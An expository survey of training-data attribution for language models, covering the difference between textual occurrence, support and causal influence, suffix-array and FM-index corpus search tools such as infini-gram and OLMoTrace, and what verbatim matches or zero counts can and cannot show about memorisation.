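Similarity is another meaning of source, and it is easy to mistake for cause. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can list the training documents closest to an output in its internal representation. The paper states that this does not establish influence, which would require approximating the effect of retraining. *DataDignity* (2026) similarly offers its ranking of candidate sources as evidence for a human reviewer, not as a way to assign legal or causal responsibility.

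### Hard cases

A stock phrase like "at the end of the day" may occur in a million documents. An auditor can find it easily but learns very little from the matches. (OLMoTrace filters out most such phrases by preferring long matches with rare words, and for any match with more than ten occurrences it shows a random ten.) As for cause, if the opening words occur 1.25 million times in a count-based model's corpus and the rest of the phrase follows them a million times, once per document, the model gives that continuation a probability of 0.8. Deleting one of the million documents lowers the probability by less than two ten-millionths, while deleting all of them lowers it to zero. No document can support the phrase, because it makes no claim.

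Neural models treat repeated text in much the same way. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. They then measured how much more accurately models predicted a document's tokens if they had trained on it. The difference was under 4 percentage points for one of many near-identical news stories about stock options, and 65 points for an unusual news item written in capital letters.

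A text search will miss a paraphrase that shares no long string with the output. In an unsmoothed count-based model, the paraphrase affects the output only if it contains the context. The paraphrase can still support the output, and in a neural model it may have helped cause the output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated how much English training text influenced a model's handling of queries translated into Korean and Turkish. The estimated influence was almost zero at 810 million parameters and grew with model size up to 52 billion parameters. Nobody retrained the models to check these estimates.

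All three relations can hold at once for a widely repeated falsehood. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found in *Diagnosing our datasets* that a non-negligible share of documents in public training corpora support disputed or debunked medical claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism. Models can then repeat these claims. If a model repeats the vaccine claim, an auditor may well find the same words in the corpus, documents that support them, and good reason to think that those documents caused the output, even though the claim is false. Rashkin's team deliberately left source quality out of their test, so an auditor has to assess it separately.

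The number of documents supporting each answer doesn't determine a neural model's output, either. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) studies models whose training text gives contradictory answers to the same question. If true and false answers are equally frequent, a model that reproduces the frequencies gives each half its probability. A network with 86 million parameters favoured the correct answer 59.0% of the time when the errors were random, though networks with 3.5 to 26 million did no better than chance.

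The document that best supports a true statement by a model may never have been in the training data. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter correctly, but the developer never collected the NASA fact sheet that lists it. The sheet fully supports the answer but contributed nothing to it. A reader can use the sheet to check the answer, but it won't help a developer find out why the model gets some other diameter wrong.

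The definition of cause works poorly for interchangeable documents. If either of two documents is enough to teach a model a fact, removing one changes nothing, so by the definition neither contributed. Yet removing both would leave the model without the fact. This can happen in a count-based model too. If a context occurs only in two copies of a web page and "salt" follows it both times, the probability of "salt" is 2/2 = 1. Removing one copy leaves it at 1/1 = 1, but removing both makes it 0/0, so the model has no estimate. The auditor of a count-based model can at least see both copies in the list of passages.

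Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, work out the general case for an idealised learner. They consider a group of m interchangeable training examples, where having at least one is worth ρ. If m is two or more, each example's value by the remove-one test is exactly zero. Its *Shapley value*, the average gain from adding it across every order in which a developer could add all the examples, is ρ/m. This is because only the first member of the group to be added contributes anything, and each member is first in 1/m of the orders. The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable way to divide credit (for paying authors, say), but it doesn't predict the effect of deleting one document.

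Removing documents in groups would reveal interchangeable ones, but the number of possible groups doubles with each added document. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) avoids retraining by training different parts of a generative model on different data, so that switching off a part removes the influence of its data. It found outputs that it could not attribute to any single source, but did not test removing several sources together. The interchangeable cause may also lie outside the training data. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that a passage in the prompt can appear to contribute nothing because the model already has the information in its weights.

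### Removing, reweighting and replacing

"What would have changed this output?" is also incomplete until the auditor says what change to the data they have in mind. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish three changes. Let f be some measured behaviour of a model with trained parameters θ, and z a training document:

$$\begin{aligned}
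\text{removing:} \quad & f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta) \\
\text{reweighting:} \quad & \left.\frac{\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)}{\partial \varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} \\
\text{replacing:} \quad & f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)
\end{aligned}$$

Here θ₋z are the parameters after training without the document, and θ_ε are the parameters after training with the document's weight raised from 1 to 1 + ε. The symbols w and w′ stand for two mixtures of training data.

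Removing, reweighting and replacing the recipe book have different effects on the probability of "salt", which is 0.30. The book contains 10 of the 100 contexts and 5 of the 30 that "salt" follows. Removing it lowers the probability by 0.022. Weighting it by 1 + ε changes the probability to (30 + 5ε)/(100 + 10ε), whose slope at ε = 0 is 0.020. Replacing it with another book that has 10 contexts gives 0.34 if "salt" follows 9 of them, and 0.25 if it follows none.

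The slope and the effect of removal are close here, but they can rank documents differently. Suppose that 35 of the other contexts come from a large food blog, and "salt" follows 12 of them. The blog's slope is 0.015, lower than the book's, but removing the blog lowers the probability by 0.023, slightly more than removing the book does.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found the same kind of disagreement in an image classifier simple enough to compute both quantities exactly, so approximation error cannot explain it. They argue that an influence claim has to specify the behaviour, the change to the data and the way the model is retrained or updated. The choice of behaviour made a large difference when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on science questions, some with wrong answers and some with mismatched explanations. Rankings based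 on the model's score for the answer picked out the wrong-answer examples well (0.64 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect), while rankings based on the loss over the explanation got only 0.11 to 0.13.

Influence functions estimate the slope, so they are evidence about very small changes in an example's weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. In four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used influence functions to find fine-tuning examples that should affect how often a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data and retrained. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the examples' responses with refusals consistently made the models decline more often, and had a larger effect than rewriting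 random examples. The influence scores identified examples worth rewriting, but did not reliably predict the effect of deleting them.

Removing a document can also mean more than one thing. The developer can train on less text or replace the document with other text, and the two may give different models. Matlin's team therefore treats the replacement data and the computing budget as part of the claim.

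### What evidence each claim needs

An auditor needs a searchable corpus to check a claim about occurrence, and the document and a careful reader to check a claim about support. Causal claims are harder to check. Matlin's team drew up a table for them that separates five questions. They wrote it for developers who choose pretraining data, but an auditor can use it just as well.

| Question | Evidence needed | What remains open |
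|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution estimates for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | A reading of the documents' content, wording and structure that considers rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern that people see |
| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Predictions tested on evidence that played no part in making them | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect, if the test only forecast attribution scores |
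| Does a change to the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures side effects | Whether the reason for trying it was right, and whether it works elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately validated account that links data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data would be best for future training |

Matlin and colleagues apply the table to work by Zachary Coalson's team, who traced a small model's toxic outputs to its training text. The team first gave each document an influence score. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%, and removing half reduced it by 33% but worsened perplexity by 21%. The document scores combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. The team then scored individual tokens and penalised the model during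 training for clusters of the highest-scoring ones, which cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. This is good evidence that the change helped, but the results don't show whether the same criterion would work on another corpus, because the tests on larger models reused the tokens selected from the same slice of web text.

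## Searching the whole training corpus for exact text

Checking whether an output's words occur in the training corpus is simple in principle, but the corpus is very large. At two bytes per token, 1.4 trillion tokens take up 2.8 terabytes, and reading them from disk at 1.2 gigabytes per second takes about 39 minutes. A practical search tool therefore sorts the corpus once in advance, so that each search reads only a tiny part of it.

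### The suffix array

Take the string "aabaca" and mark its end with #. An *ending*, or suffix, is everything from some position up to the end mark, so the string has seven endings, including the bare mark. A *suffix array* lists their starting positions in the alphabetical order of the endings, with # before "a":

| Row | Ending | Starting position | Letter just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | 7 | a |
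| 2 | a# | 6 | c |
| 3 | aabaca# | 1 | # (none) |
| 4 | abaca# | 2 | a |
| 5 | aca# | 4 | b |
| 6 | baca# | 3 | a |
| 7 | ca# | 5 | a |

The suffix array is just the column of positions: 7, 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. A program doesn't have to store the endings, because it can read each one from the text. (The last column isn't part of the suffix array, but a compressed index described below uses it.)

Endings that begin with the same letters are in neighbouring rows. The endings in rows 2 to 5 begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times in the string. Only the ending in row 4 begins with "ab", so "ab" occurs once. Each count is the number of rows in a segment of the list, and dividing the count for "ab" by the count for "a" gives a probability of 1/4 for "b" after "a". The positions in a segment also show where the matches are in the string.

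To find where a segment starts, the program compares the query with the ending in the middle row, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the start, and repeats. It finds the segment's last row the same way. Doubling the corpus adds only one comparison to each search, and a search over a trillion tokens takes about 40.

Liu and colleagues built their infini-gram engine on this structure. Each token takes two bytes and its entry in the suffix array takes five, for a total of seven. The index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, is therefore about 10 terabytes, compared with 28 for a table of 5-grams alone. One machine with 128 processors built the index in about two days. The engine covers RedPajama and three other open corpora (Dolma, the Pile and C4), which together have 5 trillion tokens and at least 2 quadrillion different n-grams.

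Counting an n-gram in RedPajama took 20 milliseconds or less on average, whether it had two tokens or a thousand. The n-gram's length hardly matters because a computer reads 4,096 bytes from the disk at a time, and comparing those bytes is much faster than reading them. The search needs little memory because the index stays on disk, and it doesn't need a graphics processor.

Small extra files record where each document begins and, if the corpus includes it, the document's web address. In one of the team's examples, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times, and the next token is always "Approach". An auditor can open all 42 passages. This provenance, which Google's published n-gram table left out, is available for n-grams of any length.

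Counts from separate indexes can also be added and subtracted. A developer who withdraws some documents can index only those documents and subtract their counts from the old ones. This removes the documents from the counts exactly, even at the scale of a modern corpus, but it doesn't change a neural network that has already trained on them.

### Using the longest context that occurs

With no limit on n, a counting model can use as much of the context as the corpus allows. The *∞-gram model* takes the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the corpus, s, and applies the usual ratio:

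$$P_\infty(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{count}(s\,w)}{\text{count}(s)}$$

In the string "aabaca", the context "ba" occurs once and is followed by "c", so the model gives "c" a probability of 1 and everything else 0. The context "da" never occurs, so the model shortens it to "a". The four occurrences of "a" have four different continuations ("a", "b", "c" and the end mark), and each gets a probability of 1/4.

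These probabilities always add up to 1 because the choice of s depends only on the context, and exactly one token follows each occurrence of s. Katz's backoff chooses a context separately for each candidate word, so it needs discounts to make its probabilities add up to 1. The ∞-gram model needs no discounts, so an auditor can check any of its probabilities with one division. However, it gives many tokens a probability of zero, which would make its own perplexity infinite. Liu's team therefore measured perplexity only for mixtures of the ∞-gram with neural models.

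Liu and colleagues tested the ∞-gram by itself by checking how often it predicted the next token of human-written text. They took 50 documents from each section of the Pile's validation set and cut each to 1,024 tokens. The model's counts came from the 360 billion tokens of the Pile's training set. To keep the model from copying the test documents, the team first removed every training document that shared at least 80% of its 13-grams with the evaluation data, about 0.6% of the total. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5.

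By this measure, the ∞-gram predicted 47% of tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same text. A model gets no credit for ranking the right token first with a probability of 0.4. This probably lowers the 5-gram model's score more, since shorter contexts tend to have more continuations, so the difference in how often each model's top guess is right may be smaller than 18 points. Long contexts still clearly helped. The median matching context was six tokens long, and when the match had at least 15 tokens, the ∞-gram was right more than 75% of the time.

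For over half of the tokens, the matching context had only one continuation in the whole corpus, and that continuation was correct 75% of the time. Accuracy didn't depend much on how often the context occurred. The model was good at completing long words and common phrases but poor at recalling facts.

An auditor can trace and recompute each of these predictions as in the recipe example, but deleting a document can change them more abruptly. In "aabaca", the model predicts "c" after "ba" with certainty because of a single occurrence. If a developer deletes the only passage that contains a context, the model switches to a shorter context, which may have very different continuations.

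### Making the index smaller than the text

A suffix array needs more space than the text it indexes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with an *FM-index*, a compressed structure that Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini published in 2000 and that is common in genetics software. An FM-index stores the last column of the table above (a, c, #, a, b, a, a) instead of the text. This column, called the Burrows–Wheeler transform, contains the same letters as the text in a different order, and a program can use it both to search the text and to rebuild it.

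The search goes backwards through the query. To count "ab", the program starts with "b". Only the ending in row 6 begins with "b", and the letter before that ending is the third "a" in the last column, so the program goes to the third ending that begins with "a", which is "abaca#" in row 4. That is the only match, so the count is one. This step works because the "a"s in the last column are in the same order as the endings that begin with "a", since both are sorted by the text after the "a".

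The same step lets the index discard most of the starting positions. Suppose it has discarded the position for row 4 but kept the one for row 3. The letter before the ending in row 4 is the second "a" in the last column, which leads to the second ending that begins with "a", in row 3. That ending starts at position 1, so the one in row 4 must start one letter later, at position 2. Infini-gram mini keeps one position in 32 and recovers the others by stepping back until it reaches a stored one.

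It also stores the rearranged text in a tree that gives frequent characters shorter codes. The tree takes about 2.1 bits per byte of text instead of 8, or 26% of the original size. With the stored positions, the index is 44% of the original size.

Xu and colleagues report that infini-gram mini's index is 7% of the size of a standard suffix array. That figure is right for a suffix array of raw bytes, which needs about 6 bytes for each byte of text, but infini-gram's index is more compact because it indexes tokens. On DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 4.3 trillion tokens, infini-gram's index comes to about 30 terabytes at 7 bytes per token, while infini-gram mini's takes up 7.5 terabytes, about a quarter as much.

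The team indexed 46 terabytes of text, a job that would take one machine with 128 virtual processors 50 days, or 75 such machines 19 hours. They estimated that indexing all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of training text, would take 1,200 machine-days. They used the index mainly to look for AI benchmark questions in web text.

Searching an FM-index is slower than searching a suffix array, because the program processes the query one character at a time, with scattered disk reads for each. Counting a string of up to ten characters took at most 0.4 seconds, but a string of 1,000 characters took 8 seconds on one month's crawl and 25 seconds on DCLM-baseline. Rebuilding 3,000 characters of a document took up to 4.5 seconds, compared with milliseconds in infini-gram. The FM-index is also impractical for finding documents that contain two different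 phrases, which infini-gram does efficiently.

### From a whole answer to its matches

Both engines look up one string at a time, but an auditor with a long answer usually doesn't know which parts of it to look up. OLMoTrace automates this choice. Liu and colleagues built it on infini-gram for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models' training data. It works in five steps:

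1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A match cannot continue past a full stop or line break, and cannot begin or end inside a word.
2. For each match, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the corpus. It keeps the matches with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten excerpts from the training data for each remaining match, chosen at random if there are more.
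4. It joins overlapping matches into one highlighted passage, and excerpts from the same document into one entry.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query here is the user's prompt together with the model's answer.

Choosing the matches with the lowest product of word frequencies favours those that are long, unusual or both. Four words that each make up 1% of a corpus have a product of 10⁻⁸, while two words that each have a frequency of one in a million have a product of 10⁻¹², so the shorter phrase is chosen first. The team originally kept the longest matches. Switching to the product raised the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant from 57% to 64%.

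In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found pages with the same words, and a reader could inspect their web addresses. In another, OLMoTrace traced "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story to fan fiction about hobbits. In a third, it matched a line of arithmetic from a correct solution to a competition problem to the same line in the post-training data.

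#### Why one lookup per position is enough

A 458-token answer contains 105,111 stretches, and looking up each one would take far too long. But at most one maximal match can start at each token, because if two matches start at the same place, the longer one contains the shorter. The program therefore only needs the longest match from each position, which it can find by looking up the rest of the answer from that position.

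Suppose the training text is "aabaca" and the model's output is "abc". The program looks up "abc", which does not occur in the text, so the search ends where "abc" would belong in the sorted list, between "abaca#" and "aca#". "abc" shares its first two letters with "abaca#" and only the first with "aca#", so the longest match from the first position is "ab". The next lookup, "bc", belongs between "baca#" and "ca#" and gives the match "b". The last lookup, "c", matches the start of "ca#". The program then drops "b", which lies inside "ab", and reports "ab" and "c".

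Checking the two neighbours is always enough. Endings that share their first few tokens with the query form an unbroken block in the sorted list, and the query's own place is inside that block or at its edge. At least one neighbour therefore shares as many opening tokens with the query as any ending in the list.

Large indexes are split into several parts, so the program searches each part and takes the longest match. It then searches again to find every place where that match occurs, which adds little time because it has just read most of the data from disk. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes another version of the pipeline, SimpleTrace, which adds a shortcut. If the longest match starting at one token has m tokens, the longest match starting at the next token must have at least m − 1, so the full lookup is often unnecessary.

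#### Speed and relevance

For the largest model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Of those tokens, 4.575 trillion come from pretraining, 34 billion from mid-training, a shorter stage on selected text, and 1.6 billion from post-training. Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations from internal use, with answers averaging 458 tokens. The steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 40 terabytes of solid-state disks and no graphics processor. Most of that time goes to disk reads, about 960 for each token of the answer.

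A human expert rated the five highest-ranked documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document scored 1.90 on average and the top five 1.43. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the same results at 1.73 and 1.28, and its scores mostly agreed with the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73). The team then used GPT-4o's scores to adjust the settings, which raised its averages to 1.82 and 1.50. With the final settings, 63% of first documents and 55% of the top five scored 2 or 3.

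More than a third of the top-ranked documents were, at best, loosely related to the conversation. The final scores may also be somewhat too high, because the automatic judge that produced them also guided the adjustments, and no human rated the final version.

Even a perfect score would only mean that a document was on the right topic. Liu and colleagues rightly warn against treating matches as causes or evidence, since OLMoTrace doesn't use the model's parameters. It would find the same matches if a person had typed the same answer to the same prompt.

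Ai2's publicity has been less careful. Its November 2025 *Olmo 3* announcement advertises "full traceability back to training data". A passage that Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog adds that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". Verbatim matches cannot show why a model does something, but they can suggest documents whose influence someone could then test by other means.

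### Which corpora outsiders can search

Three public services cover most of what an outsider could search in 2026:

| Service | What it searches | Type of search |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace, in Ai2's online Playground | The training data of two OLMo 2 models and OLMoE; Ai2 added Olmo 3 in November 2025 | Finds matches for a whole answer |
| Infini-gram, list of June 2026 | The same OLMo 2 and OLMoE data, plus DCLM-baseline, Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4 | Counts and locates token sequences |
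| Infini-gram mini, list of July 2026 | Common Crawl from January to July 2025, DCLM-baseline and the Pile (83 terabytes of text in all) | Counts and locates any string of characters |

The lists come from infini-gram's *API Endpoint* and infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for querying the two engines over the internet. Neither list includes Olmo 3's training data, so an outsider could not count phrases in it through these services, though they could trace the model's answers in the Playground. The lists also omit the training data of all leading commercial chatbots, which the developers keep secret. The training data for Marin, from Stanford, and Apertus, from Switzerland, is missing too, although it is public and anyone with enough disk space could index it.

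A Common Crawl index can show that a sentence was on an archived web page in a certain month, but a model may never have trained on that page, because developers discard much of what they download.

Even for a single model, search results can depend on which index is used. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counts sentences from books in the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, and notes that its index leaves out a short final stage of training. Infini-gram's indexes named after the finished models are about 35 billion tokens larger because they also cover mid-training and post-training.

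Simple counts from infini-gram are exact, but its public service estimates some other results and marks them as approximate. If a context occurs more than 1,000 times, the service estimates what follows it from a sample of 1,000 occurrences. It also samples when someone searches for two common words near each other, so a search for "birds" near "oil" may return zero even if the corpus contains such passages.

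Few corpora on this scale have a public searchable index. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (November 2026) wrote that they knew of none other than infini-gram's, though infini-gram mini seems to be a second, since it covers all of DCLM-baseline. Earlier tools, such as the one for the 1.6 terabytes of text behind the BLOOM model, have closed or require users to run the index themselves.

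Their own system uses infini-gram to find documents that express an idea in different words. A language model suggests related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for "vicarious trauma", and the program searches for combinations of them. On 301 test queries, the key phrases alone matched 70% of the relevant documents, and adding the related terms raised this to 85%. But these broad searches returned an average of 3.8 million documents per query. After narrowing and ranking, the first 1,000 results contained only 39% of the relevant documents, and the median search took 33 seconds.

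*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) extends suffix-array search to text that differs slightly from the query. The program replaces, inserts or deletes words in the query, using embeddings to find changes that keep the meaning similar. The number of variants would grow exponentially with the length of the query, so after each word the program drops every variant that doesn't occur in the corpus. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these searches took less than 0.28 seconds.

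Exact lookups were about 33 times faster than infini-gram's. The program keeps a sparse sample of the sorted list in memory and uses it to narrow the search, so it reads the disk once instead of dozens of times. The faster lookups require an index of 21.6 terabytes, or about 16 bytes per token. Yoneda and colleagues offer a public demonstration, but its English corpus has only about 100 billion tokens.

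## What a text match or a zero count can show

A search of the training corpus returns either the places where a string occurs or a count of zero. A match proves that the words were in the corpus, while a zero proves only that the index doesn't contain that exact string. Auditors usually want to conclude more, for instance that the model copied a passage or composed it without a source. Whether a match supports such a conclusion depends on how often the same words would turn up anyway, and whether a zero does depends on how many ways the search could have missed a copy.

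### Matches that need no copying

People who have never seen a corpus also write phrases that occur in it, so their match rate is a baseline for a model's. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured this baseline against the Pile, indexing all 334 billion of its tokens. They had Pythia-12B, the largest of a family of open models trained on the Pile, write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens. They compared these with 500 documents of up to 1,000 tokens, from Reddit and scientific papers, that people had written after the Pile's collection date.

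| Text | 2-token runs found in the Pile | 10-token runs | 100-token runs | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New human text | 95% | 2% | 0% | 66 tokens |
| Pythia-12B | 92% | 7% | 1% | 376 tokens |

A ten-token match is 3.5 times as common in the model's text as in people's. If shared phrases and coincidence produce matches at the same rate in both, about two of every seven ten-token matches in the model's text can be explained without copying. A 100-token match is much stronger evidence of copying, since the human sample contains none.

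The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Merrill and colleagues also tried the Pile's validation documents, which are supposed to be separate from the training set. A quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% appeared there in full, probably because the Pile contains so many duplicates. Against this baseline, Pythia's text would have looked more original than human writing at every length.

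Match rates also depend on how tokens are sampled. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which makes probable tokens even more likely, raised the share of Pythia's ten-token runs that matched from 7% to 29%. Some of that increase may come from stock wording rather than copying, because the most probable continuation of a phrase is often the most common one.

A long match rules out coincidence, but it may be little help in identifying the source. Pythia produced a 64-token run from the Apache software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile, and another of the same length from Linux code that occurs 213,000 times. The model surely learned both from its training data, but nobody could say from which documents. An auditor needs a match that is both long and rare to trace an output to a source.

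In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested whether copied passages can be found by looking for text that the model was very sure about. They gave the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model short quotations from Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics, and had it continue each one five times, for 800 continuations in all. They picked out every run of six tokens in which the model gave each token a probability of at least 0.9, and used infini-gram to look up all 4,701 runs in the Pile.

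Only 41% of the runs occurred in the Pile at all. About 20% occurred between one and 49 times, few enough for a person to read through the sources, and about 21% occurred 50 times or more. The share with a match varied by subject, at 67% for runs about drugs but only 25% for those about nuclear physics, perhaps because the Pile contains many biomedical papers that repeat long drug names. Some valid technical phrases had no match, such as "the exchanged keys are computationally indistinguishable from" in cryptography.

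High confidence is therefore a poor sign of verbatim copying. But some of the zeros are probably false, because Pythia and the infini-gram index split text into tokens differently. A match may not show memorisation either. About a fifth of the runs repeated part of the prompt, which itself came from the Pile. Wuhrmann and colleagues label runs with one to four matches "memorization", but one of their examples is "to the evaluation of a cryptographic", which anyone writing about cryptography might produce. Without a human baseline for six-token runs, a low count is not enough to distinguish a memorised phrase from an ordinary but uncommon one.

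Even a long, distinctive match can come from an unexpected source. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a song's lyrics matched text in a corpus. Matches of at least 25 words covered 56% of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in one corpus of OLMo training data. The matches for this song came from at least 147 documents, including a Python file and a sandwich review. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after the same corpus was complete, yet seven-word matches covered about 20% of it because it quotes a poem from 1910. An auditor who saw only the matches could have concluded that the song was in the training data.

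### Zeros that hide a copy

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, the September 2026 study of sentences from novels, treats every infini-gram count as a lower bound on the number of copies. If a website reprints a sentence with a curly quotation mark instead of a straight one, or with a line break in a different place, the tokens differ and the search misses that copy. The count also excludes copies in stages of training that weren't indexed.

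A zero can also mean that the search failed. An index returns nothing if it is offline, has received too many requests, or is sent a badly formed one, and a program that doesn't check for errors records this as zero. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* therefore begins every batch of searches with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and saves no results if the count for that phrase is zero.

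Programs divide text into tokens differently, which causes errors that such a check might not catch. Infini-gram mini avoids these errors because it stores characters instead of tokens, but it is case-sensitive, so it would miss a sentence retyped in capitals.

All this makes long strings a bad choice for testing absence. Suppose that each token of a reprinted passage has a small chance ε of differing from the original, independently of the others. A copy of L tokens then survives exact search with probability

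$$(1-\varepsilon)^L$$

With ε = 1%, this is 86% for a 15-token sentence, 61% for 50 tokens and 15% for a 190-token paragraph. Real differences aren't independent, and many copies of a book may share the same ones, so having many copies helps less than one would expect. In the study of novels, a 140-word paragraph typically had a count of zero, even though the corpus contained many copies of the books. Most shorter passages kept roughly the same count up to forty words, but a minority dropped to a tenth of their count or less past 25 words, and one dropped to zero within ten words.

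A longer match is therefore better evidence of copying, but a zero count for a longer string is weaker evidence that the text is absent. To check whether a book is missing from a corpus, it is better to search for several distinctive sentences than for one long extract. The study used sentences of 10 to 16 words.

### Copying that is almost exact

Even a correct zero doesn't show that the model composed the text itself. In the deletion experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues removed between 76,648 and 175,813 sequences from the training data, depending on the size of the model, and the models still completed up to 40% of them.

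Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment as one of ten in a single training run. Their model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, about six times as many as in the original experiment. It completed 74.4% of the sequences, though none of them occurred verbatim in its training data. The larger corpus may have contained more near-duplicates, but the two experiments also differ in other ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

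Liu and colleagues also showed how to produce this effect on purpose. They chose three recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including a passage from a *New York Times* article, that the models could not have seen or almost certainly had not. They made 2,000 damaged versions of each text and fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families on them. When they replaced about half of the tokens at random, even the smallest model, with 500 million parameters, learned to complete the original exactly. Randomly changing the case of letters also generally worked. Cutting the text into 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed. A dishonest developer could use such methods to train a model on the answers to a test and still truthfully report that no long passage of the test was in the training data.

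Small changes can also appear in the output. If a model trained on an exact copy of a book but reproduces it with a comma missing, a search for the whole output returns zero. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how often this happens. They gave a model 50 tokens of a training document and computed the probability that it would continue with the next 50, counting the passage as *extractable* if this was at least one in a thousand. They then repeated the test with the combined probability of all continuations within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

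Adding up the probabilities of all those continuations is impossible, since there are more than a trillion with just two replacements. Instead, the program builds continuations one token at a time and keeps only the 20 most probable at each step. A memorised passage has a very high probability at nearly every token, so close variants of it tend to be kept. Because the sum leaves out the continuations that were dropped, it may underestimate the true total but can't exceed it.

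Of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, 1.42% could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B word for word, or 2.57% counting near-exact versions. The rates were close to zero for 5,000 passages published after the model's training data was collected, so the method wasn't just picking up text that is easy to predict.

The effect was larger for Meta's Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, which is known to be in the Llama models' training data. Of 4,324 extractable passages, 1,606 passed the threshold only because near-exact versions were counted. For 1,289 of those, the model could not have produced the exact text, because the sampling rule allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each position. Many of the changes were trivial. In one passage, the model wrote "money— that" where the book has "money—that". Near-exact versions of that passage had a combined probability of 0.777.

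An auditor can find copies like these by searching for parts of the output. Five edits leave at least 45 of the 50 tokens unchanged, in at most six pieces, so at least one piece must be eight tokens or longer. Looking up every run of eight tokens would therefore always find a match if the index contains the passage and tokenizes it the same way. But runs that short also match by coincidence, so several from the same document, in the same order, would be much stronger evidence of copying than one.

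### Whether copies leave a trace in the model

Without a searchable corpus, an outsider has only statistical signals such as perplexity to judge whether a model trained on a text. *Membership tests* use these signals and assume that a model's loss is lower on text it trained on than on similar new text. Some evidence seems to support this. Merrill and colleagues found that Pythia's loss on the last token of a long n-gram was about half as large if the n-gram occurred in the Pile. But common phrases are also easier to predict, whether or not the model trained on them.

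*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* uses exact counts to separate these explanations. The first test compares 162 sentences from the middle of six novels with sentences that the corpus doesn't contain, most of them made by replacing one word of a real sentence with a near-synonym. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen real sentence has a lower loss than a randomly chosen absent one, so guessing would give 0.5. OLMo 2 1B scored 0.60. The score did not rise with the number of copies. It was 0.66 for sentences with one to nine copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999, with differences within the margin of error.

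Twelve famous lines, with a median of 1,192 copies, scored 0.83 when compared with altered versions of themselves. The same lines scored 0.94 on the same model when compared with newly written modern prose, so the score depends on the comparison sentences.

Comparing a sentence with a version that has one word replaced is not a fair test either. In more than 90% of the pairs from the novels, the original had a lower loss than the altered version, and its tokens were about 1.5 times as probable on average, so a test based on this comparison would look extremely accurate. But within the margin of error, the difference was the same for sentences with one copy as for those with a hundred. It therefore mostly reflects that Austen's and Melville's words fit their sentences better than synonyms taken from a table.

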